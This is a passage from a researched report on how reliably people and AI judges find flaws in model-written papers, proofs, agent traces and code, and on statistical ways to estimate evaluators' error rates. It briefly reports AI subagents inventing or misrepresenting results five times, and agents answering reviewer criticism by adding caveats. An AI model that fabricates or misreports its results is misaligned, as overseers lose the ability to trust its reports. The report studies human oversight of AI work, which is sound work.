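The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism as they worked. A model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and raised many of the human reviewers' objections. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Checking a long piece of work therefore requires judging which faults undermine it, as well as finding them. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

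Ordinary peer review is a weaker test. Reviewers have a few hours, and NeurIPS, the conference both papers were meant for, does not expect them to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. If reviewers accept a poor paper 20% of the time, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

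### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Research-level proofs are long and specialized, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. This is so even though a proof is either valid or not, which should make mathematics easier to check than most long work. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

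A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

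About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that people still have to assess the assumptions and significance of those results. For the rest, people also have to check the proof. If the same share holds for the 372 families, about 216 have no computer-checked proof. If each took a working week to read, one mathematician would need more than four years, and no mathematician knows all the fields involved.

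Early attempts at review were limited. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Poor writing slowed other reviewers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible.

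After one day, 3 of the 722 had been withdrawn. That rate, 0.4%, is low mostly because people had checked so little by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

### Records of what an agent did

Evaluators may have to judge an AI agent's actions as well as its result, since the agent can reach the right answer after deleting a file it should have kept. The record of those actions, called a trace, can be very long.

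*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which a redesigned display made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate, also tested three formats for trace summaries on 12 people. They found the most errors with a design called Specification, which was also their favorite, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they liked least. By contrast, Lim and colleagues had found that people preferred reasoning-trace formats that made them worse at detecting errors. The newer study is too small to settle whether evaluators' preferences are a good guide to which formats help them find errors.

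Reviewers may also pay less attention as the work goes on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an observation that four software engineers became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. It also cites interviews in which developers described spot-checking an agent's work rather than reviewing all of it. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describes shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Some developers reduce how much they have to review by restricting the agent in advance or agreeing on a plan with it. This may prevent an early error from spreading, which reviewing the finished work can't do.

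Many agents also write a summary of their work, and a busy reviewer who reads only the summary may miss errors in it. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, subagents, which carry out parts of a task for a main agent, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five. A person reading the subagents' reports would have needed to check the underlying results to catch these errors.

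People may not realize how little they are checking. In interviews and observations with 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe relaxing their oversight but might not notice it as it happened. Its main experiment, with 36 people supervising a coding agent, therefore recorded where they looked as well as what they concluded. Developers could likewise log which files and sources evaluators open, since evaluators may sincerely overstate how thoroughly they read a long output.

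## How well do people find flaws in model-written code?

Code is easier to check than a research report in one respect, because an evaluator can run it and see what it does. Developers still miss many flaws. In two experiments, researchers planted security flaws in short programs, and between 3% and 65% of reviewers found a given flaw without being told to look for one. The researchers wrote these programs themselves rather than using model-written code. Studies of code by recent AI agents measure how often experienced developers reject it and how much of it they review, but not how many flaws they miss.

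### Reading, running and testing

People can check code by reading it, running it or writing tests for it. A reader can notice a problem in a part of the program that rarely runs, but has to work out what the code does and may not know how the rest of the system uses it. Running the code shows what it does, but only for the inputs the evaluator tries. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the evaluator expects. Evaluators can rerun a test after every change, but tests find only the problems that evaluators thought to check for.

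The following Python function is supposed to return the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list, and the function sorts the list and returns the number in the middle position. An evaluator might test it on [5], [3, 1, 2] and [9, 7, 8, 1, 2], and it correctly returns 5, 2 and 7. But for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5, because it doesn't average the two middle values when the list has an even length. All three test lists had odd lengths, and more tests on odd-length lists would not have revealed the bug.

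Many flaws affect far fewer inputs than this one. If a flaw shows up on 1% of inputs, three randomly chosen tests will all pass 97% of the time, and an evaluator would need 299 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing it. Suppose 30 out of 100 functions have such a flaw. After three random tests each, about 29 of them will have passed, along with the 70 good ones. About 29% of the functions that passed are then flawed, compared with 30% before testing. Testing unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number, works better, but the evaluator has to know which inputs are likely to cause trouble.

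Other flaws don't change the output. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks and let 33 of them use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One participant asked it for code to sign a message digitally, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed. The code produced working signatures but was insecure. Another tested a function that writes whole numbers with commas, but the tests did not reveal that it reserved too little memory for its result and could overflow. A later section describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which people also judged model-written programs.

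### Planted security flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Each person's code contained one of two vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. One version pasted the user's input straight into a database query, so an attacker could type in commands. This is SQL injection, an attack found in textbooks. The other version accepted negative quantities. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

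Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two vulnerabilities in 160 lines of code that registers users of a web service. The program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. It also protected passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long been able to break. The researchers gave 33 reviewers no special instructions and told 41 others from the start to focus on security.

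| Vulnerability | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative quantity (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in the log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

For 2021, the last column also counts the people who found the vulnerability on their second look. For 2022, it shows the separate group that received the security instruction.

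The instruction in the 2022 experiment raised average detection from 12% to 54%. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds. Their detection rate was between four and five times as high. Two other groups received both the instruction and security checklists that covered both vulnerabilities, but they did not do significantly better than the group given the instruction alone.

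Reviewers without the instruction most often said they had missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something else or had overlooked the relevant lines. One had been checking the code's structure and readability. A few who missed MD5 said that finding it wasn't their responsibility. Evaluators asked which of two programs is better, with no mention of security, may approach the task the same way.

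In the 2021 experiment, 45 of the 66 people who reviewed code with the negative-quantity flaw never found it, even after learning that the code contained a vulnerability, so inattention was not the only problem. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which some people mistook for the vulnerability. About half of all participants reported that bug in the first review, and none of the others reported it in the second. They may have been looking only for security problems by then, so asking evaluators to concentrate on one kind of flaw could make them miss others.

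These counts also leave out false alarms. Braz and colleagues cite an older study by Edmundson and colleagues, who hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the reviewers who seemed better may therefore just have been more willing to report anything suspicious, which is a difference in criterion in signal detection theory.

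Both of Braz and colleagues' experiments used volunteers whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the 2022 experiment did not finish it. Those who finished may have been unusually interested in code review, but they had less reason to be careful than someone reviewing code for their own employer.

### Confidence in insecure code

In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with the AI assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks.

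| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each person changes that group's percentages by about seven points. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for people's backgrounds and corrected for running several tests, the difference was not statistically significant on any single task. Across all tasks combined, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

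People with the assistant still rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did on every task. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Within the assistant group, people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure code, with average trust ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 respectively on the file-access task.

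Trust may have led people to check less, or people who knew little about security may have trusted the assistant more and made more mistakes. In either case, asking evaluators how confident they are would be a poor way to find code that needs a second review. A reminder about security might not solve this, since Perry and colleagues had told participants that the problems were security-related. Codex is long out of date, so the table is weak evidence of how secure code from current assistants is.

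### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed its tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, a model has to fix a reported problem in an open-source project. According to OpenAI, one set of tests should pass only if the problem is fixed, and another checks whether the rest of the program still works. These tests come from the projects' developers, so they should be harder to pass than a few tests an evaluator writes in a hurry.

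For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of these projects. Of those patches, 265 had passed the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not know which patches came from AI.

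The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style. Others had errors that the maintainers believed the tests had missed, either breaking other code or failing to fix the problem.

METR adjusts a model's acceptance rate by dividing it by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. That score equals the share of good patches only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean only 41% of the patches were good. METR did not plant any flaws, so its data can't show how often maintainers accepted bad patches.

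Some rejections were probably matters of judgment. The maintainers rated the human patches, on average, about 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many of the rejected ones needed only small changes. But even when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the AI models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so disagreements over small changes don't explain most of the gap.

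The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' normal automated checks, and the agents had one attempt, without the chance to respond to criticism that human contributors normally get. Newer models may do better. Tests can also reject working solutions, as OpenAI found with some tests in SWE-Bench Pro, but that seems to have been rare here. METR's maintainers reviewed AI patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those problems.

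### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Outside experiments, reviewers have to keep up with however much code their colleagues produce. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written.

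The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

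For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, and the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave twice as many approvals without comment. This doesn't prove that reviewers skipped the code, since a careful reader may find nothing wrong.

The fall in human review affected the company's code in general, not AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, and wrote about 9% more comments on them.

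*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the AI-assisted ones. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

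According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human-written ones on average, but those from four of the five agents also attracted more comments. Neither speed nor the number of comments measures how many flaws reviewers found. A fast merge may mean the reviewer was careless or the change was simple.

### What a flat revert rate can show

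If reviewers at He and colleagues' company were missing more flaws, developers might have had to revert (undo) more changes after merging them, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, though, because more lenient reviewers would also keep it high.

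The revert rate depends on more than the number of flaws:

revert rate = share of merged changes with a flaw × chance that someone notices it × chance that the team reverts the change

The revert rate can stay the same even when the share of changes with a flaw doubles. If 4% of changes have a flaw, people notice half of the flaws, and teams revert half of the changes where they notice one, the revert rate is 1%. If 8% have a flaw but people notice only a quarter of the flaws, the rate is still 1%. People could well notice fewer flaws when fewer of them read the code. For example, a password in a log file may go unnoticed for years because the program works normally.

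A flat revert rate is better evidence against a surge of changes that break the product immediately than against hidden defects, since users would notice immediate breakage even if reviewers missed it. He and colleagues likewise conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain. The total number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays flat. They estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts became a smaller share.

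Developers often repair a flaw with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. Developers did so no more often than they opened a new feature, but this test misses repairs made later or by someone else. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no records of what each fix was for, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new AI-written code.

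## How can error rates be estimated without known answers?

The hardest questions have no gold label to check a verdict against, and nobody has a list of the flaws that reviewers missed. But when several people judge the same items, researchers can use the pattern of their agreement to estimate how often each person is wrong. To do this, researchers usually assume that evaluators make mistakes independently. If evaluators share a bias, the estimated error rates can be far too low.

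### From agreement to accuracy

If two evaluators each judge yes-or-no items correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share of items equal to p² + (1 − p)², the formula from an earlier section. Two people who are both 80% accurate therefore agree on 68% of items. A researcher who sees 68% agreement can infer 80% accuracy only by also assuming that the two people are equally accurate and do better than guessing. Accuracies of 95% and 70% would also produce 68% agreement.

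With a third evaluator, researchers no longer have to assume equal accuracy. Let e = 2p − 1 for each person, so that e is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any pair of evaluators:

2 × agreement − 1 = e of one × e of the other

Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their e values are then 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve evaluator 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of evaluator 1's e: 0.48 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.72. The three e values are therefore about 0.85, 0.57 and 0.42, and the accuracies about 92%, 78% and 71%.

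The method needs many items. With 100 items, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points. If evaluators 2 and 3 had agreed on 57% of items instead of 62%, the formula would have given evaluator 1 an impossible accuracy of 106%. With 1,000 items, the typical error in that rate is about 1.5 points, which would put evaluator 1's estimated accuracy between 90% and 95%.

### Dawid and Skene's model

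This calculation gives each evaluator a single accuracy, but a lenient evaluator makes more mistakes on wrong outputs than on right ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that estimates these error rates separately. One of their examples involved five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. For yes-or-no verdicts on a model's outputs, the estimation works like this:

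1. Give each output a starting probability of being right, such as the share of evaluators who accepted it.
2. Use these probabilities as provisional gold labels to estimate each evaluator's error rates. An output with a 70% chance of being right counts as 0.7 of a right output and 0.3 of a wrong one.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is right, so that verdicts from more reliable evaluators count for more.
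4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". It looks for the error rates that make the observed verdicts most probable.

The finished model's answer can differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) show this in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* with an example that also applies to AI outputs. Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed. Evaluator 1 flags 75% of flawed outputs but also 40% of good ones, evaluator 2 flags 65% and 30%, and evaluator 3 flags 90% and 20%. If the first two flag an output and the third accepts it, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for a flawed output and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for a good one, so the chance that the output is flawed is only 11%. An evaluator who flags outputs at random has no effect on this result.

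Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why estimating error rates without known answers takes at least three evaluators. Two evaluators' yes-or-no verdicts provide three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each person and the true share of positive cases. Three evaluators' verdicts provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

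Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Each pair of readers agreed on between 93% and 96% of the X-rays, but the model estimated from their readings that only 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the readers missed many of these cases.

| Reader | Healthy men wrongly marked | Affected men missed |
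|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 24% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 36% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25% |

The figures for missed cases are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points, because so few men were affected. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given lower rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. Reader 2 looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that readers 1 and 3 may instead have made the same mistakes.

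### Items that are hard for everyone

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently of one another once the true answer is known. This assumption fails when some items are harder than others, even if no evaluator is biased. Suppose evaluators judge half of the items with 95% accuracy and the other half with 55%, for an average of 75%. Two of them will agree on 70.5% of all items, from which the basic formula gives an estimated accuracy of 82%.

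Later models therefore include difficulty. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each evaluator an ability a and each item an easiness b:

P(right verdict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × b))

In a model that accounts for evaluator ability and item easiness, an evaluator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1 and 60% of the time on one with easiness 0.2. But *CARE* (2026) points out that such models still typically assume that evaluators' errors are independent of one another, given the true answer and the item's difficulty.

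Difficulty also distorts estimates of how many flaws remain in a long output. Walter and Irwig describe using capture-recapture in medicine to estimate how many cases two screening tests both missed. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that every reported flaw is real and that the reviewers work independently.

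Now suppose an output contains ten obvious flaws that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and ten subtle ones that each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds ten flaws on average, about eight of which the other also finds, so the estimated total is only about 12. Together they have found nearly 12, so the estimate suggests that almost no flaws remain undetected, although about eight have been missed.

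### When everyone makes the same mistake

Return to the three evaluators with accuracies of 92%, 78% and 71%. Suppose a fifth of the items they now judge contain a trap, such as a polished argument for a false claim, and all three give the same wrong verdict on those items. They judge the other four-fifths as before. Their agreement rates rise to 79.2%, 74.4% and 69.6%, and the formula gives these results:

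| Evaluator | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 93% |
| 2 | 63% | 84% |
| 3 | 57% | 79% |

All three have become less accurate, but the method's estimates of their accuracy have risen. If the extra items had been so easy that everyone judged them correctly, the agreement rates would have been the same, and evaluator 1's true accuracy would have been 94%. More items or a better algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, because the verdicts match in both.

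Walter and Irwig write that if errors are correlated, the correlation is most likely to be positive. Clinicians with similar training, for example, are likely to misclassify the same patients. With four or more evaluators, researchers can test whether the verdicts fit a model that assumes independent errors. Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss correlated errors, and that a poor fit can have other causes.

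Researchers have measured correlated errors more directly in LLM judges, using comparisons with known answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on 1,133 pairs and found an average correlation of 0.206 between two judges' errors. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with this correlation provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and a hundred would still be equivalent to fewer than five. Using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that even with access to gold labels, established ways of combining verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' results and those of independent voters. Similar measurements of people judging AI outputs would show how far the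 problem extends beyond LLMs.

Some new methods try to model the shared bias. *CARE* separates quality from other influences that may affect all judges, such as length or formality. When judges agree, *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive. But as the trap example shows, quality and bias can produce identical verdicts, so these methods need further assumptions or evidence from outside the panel.

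### Seeded items, second looks and outcomes

Seeded items, which have known answers and look like ordinary work, can reveal errors that evaluators share. If an evaluator gets 74 out of 100 seeded items right when agreement among evaluators implies 93% accuracy, the difference is far too large to be chance and points to shared errors.

Small sets of seeded items give imprecise results, especially for false acceptance. If 20 of 100 seeded outputs are wrong and an evaluator accepts eight of those 20, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be from 20% to 60%. The seeded items must also resemble the real work, and evaluators must not be able to recognize them. Both conditions are hard to meet, because buyers mostly know the answers to easier questions and planted mistakes may look artificial. The answer key can also contain errors, as FrontierMath's did.

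A buyer can instead have someone with more time or expertise judge a sample of the real items again. The sample has to include items the first evaluators agreed on. Sending only disputed items to an expert is cheaper, but in the example above it would miss every trap. Rechecking only rejected outputs would likewise miss every false acceptance.

Second judgments contain errors too. Suppose an evaluator is 80% accurate and an expert is 95% accurate. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 77% of items, so treating the expert as infallible slightly understates the evaluator's accuracy. If the evaluator also makes every mistake the expert makes, they will agree on 85%, which overstates it. Hiding the evaluator's verdict from the expert makes the expert less likely to repeat the evaluator's mistakes.

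Later events sometimes show whether an evaluator was right, as when a forecast comes true or a program fails in use. Such outcomes are useful if they depend mainly on the quality of the output and someone records them. An output with a hidden flaw can look like a success, as with flawed code that nobody reverts, and rejected outputs usually have no outcome because nobody uses them. For preference labels, the natural outcome to measure is the performance of the model trained on them, but that is known only months later and reflects the combined work of many annotators.

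### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction schemes are an alternative to paying evaluators for matching the majority. They are meant to make honest reporting the best strategy even when nobody knows the right answer. One version pays two evaluators based on how often their verdicts on the same item match, minus how often one's verdict matches the other's verdict on a different item. If both accept everything, both rates are 100% and they earn nothing.

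Suppose two evaluators each choose between two answers and are right 75% of the time. They match on 62.5% of items, and their choices on different items would match 50% of the time, so honest work earns the difference, 12.5 points. If the longer answer is right half the time, an evaluator who always picks it earns nothing on average when the other checks honestly. Checking honestly is the best response to an evaluator who does the same. But if both always pick the longer answer, they match on every item and earn 50 points, four times as much as for honest work.

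Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose only 40% of evaluators pick the better of two answers, but on average people predicted that 25% would. Those who picked it score ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, while the majority score ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. Unlike payment by majority, this scoring method can reward people who are right when most are wrong. The method requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think.

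*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace this assumption. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), which proposes a newer scheme, warns that rewarding effort may also be unfair to people with little time or familiarity with the task.

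There is little evidence that these payments improve preference labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which covers assessing and paying preference annotators, used existing datasets and calculated preference probabilities for its numerical experiments, so they can't show how paid people would behave. Even a perfect payment scheme would only get evaluators to report what they believe, and if a persuasive wrong answer has convinced all of them, their honest reports will be wrong.

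### Reliability when people have different tastes

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that add a reliability parameter β for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

If A's score is one point higher, an annotator with a β of 3 picks A 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.2 picks A 55% of the time. The second annotator's labels therefore have less influence on the scores. According to the review, a single β per annotator can't represent an annotator who is reliable about code and unreliable about medicine.

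*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating annotators' reliability and estimating the preferred answer, much as Dawid and Skene did, and then uses the reliability estimates to weight the training data. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute its assumption that each comparison has a true preference.

Estimates of error rates can also mistake stable preferences for errors. Suppose 70% of annotators consistently prefer short answers and 30% consistently prefer long ones. A model that estimates a single true preference will treat the 30% as always wrong. Dawid and Skene's model would even count their votes for a long answer as evidence for the short one, because it reverses the verdicts of annotators who consistently err.

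### Testing whether an LLM can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that uses human labels to decide whether an LLM can replace human annotators when no gold labels exist. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM match the remaining annotators. It then calculates the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM.

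The LLM wins against a person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the cost of human labor. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If an expert's share is 85%, the LLM's share must be significantly above 65%, so the LLM can win even if it matches the others less well than the expert does. It passes the whole test if it wins against at least half of the people.

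On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six 2024 LLMs passed with at least one prompting method. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared two chatbot conversations, the task most like the comparisons used in RLHF.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item, which most preference datasets don't meet. The test replaces one of three human labels per item with the LLM's and checks whether agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by up to 10%. Across 18 newer LLMs and 20 datasets, 35.3% of the 201 model-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 47.3% passed when each model used its best prompting method. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement, corrected for chance, is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below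 0.1.

One of the datasets, a set of pictures, had gold labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, people identified 94% of the pictures correctly, so there was little room for shared mistakes.

Where people often make the same mistakes, an LLM judge can pass by making them too. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote, even when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test also can't detect errors that an LLM shares with people. On MultiPref, replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. The model may recognize good answers more reliably than a typical annotator, or it may apply the annotators' shared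 tastes more consistently. The second explanation is plausible because Jha found that LLM judges sided with crowdworkers more often than with experts. Seeded pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more confident would help to test it.

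## Do training and rubrics make evaluators more accurate?

A developer whose evaluators make too many mistakes can train them, hire different people, write better guidelines or change the form of the verdict. The best evidence for improving accuracy is for practice with feedback. Guidelines and rubrics can make evaluators agree with each other more without making them more accurate, and a poor rubric can make their verdicts much worse.

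### Selecting people by test scores

Developers can screen evaluators with a test, but a short test partly selects for luck. Suppose evaluators' true accuracy varies around 75% with a standard deviation of five points, and each person takes a 50-item test. Chance typically moves a score by about six points, so someone who scores 87% probably has a true accuracy of about 80%. With 400 items, someone with the same score would probably have a true accuracy of about 85%.

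The test also has to measure accuracy rather than agreement with the developer's current staff, since applicants may match the staff by making the same mistakes.

### Practice, feedback and warnings

Much of the research on training comes from performance appraisal, in which people rate employees' work. Frame-of-reference training gives raters a common standard. A trainer explains what weak and strong performance look like on each scale, has trainees rate a practice example, and then tells them which ratings they should have given and why. Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) combined the results of studies on this and three other kinds of training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated that analysis in *Rater training revisited* (2012), with over four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though by more on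 some measures than on others.

"Accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to ratings that experts have settled on, which can themselves be wrong.

*Rater training*, an experiment published in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the parts of the method separately. Repeated practice made people's ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. Teaching raters the standard made them agree more with each other, but they were no more accurate than a control group. A developer that explained its guidelines to contractors and then measured only their agreement could wrongly conclude that the explanation had made them more accurate.

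Warning people about common errors has worked less well. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, error training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Error training reduced the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of specific qualities, but did not make ratings more accurate. Accuracy training did, and people who received both kinds were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced the halo effect without improving accuracy.

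Raters who try to avoid the halo effect may give mixed ratings to someone who did everything well. Similarly, evaluators who hear that people overrate long answers might start to reject long answers even when they are better.

Training has helped peer reviewers only slightly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at a medical journal to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, reports in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7. According to ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

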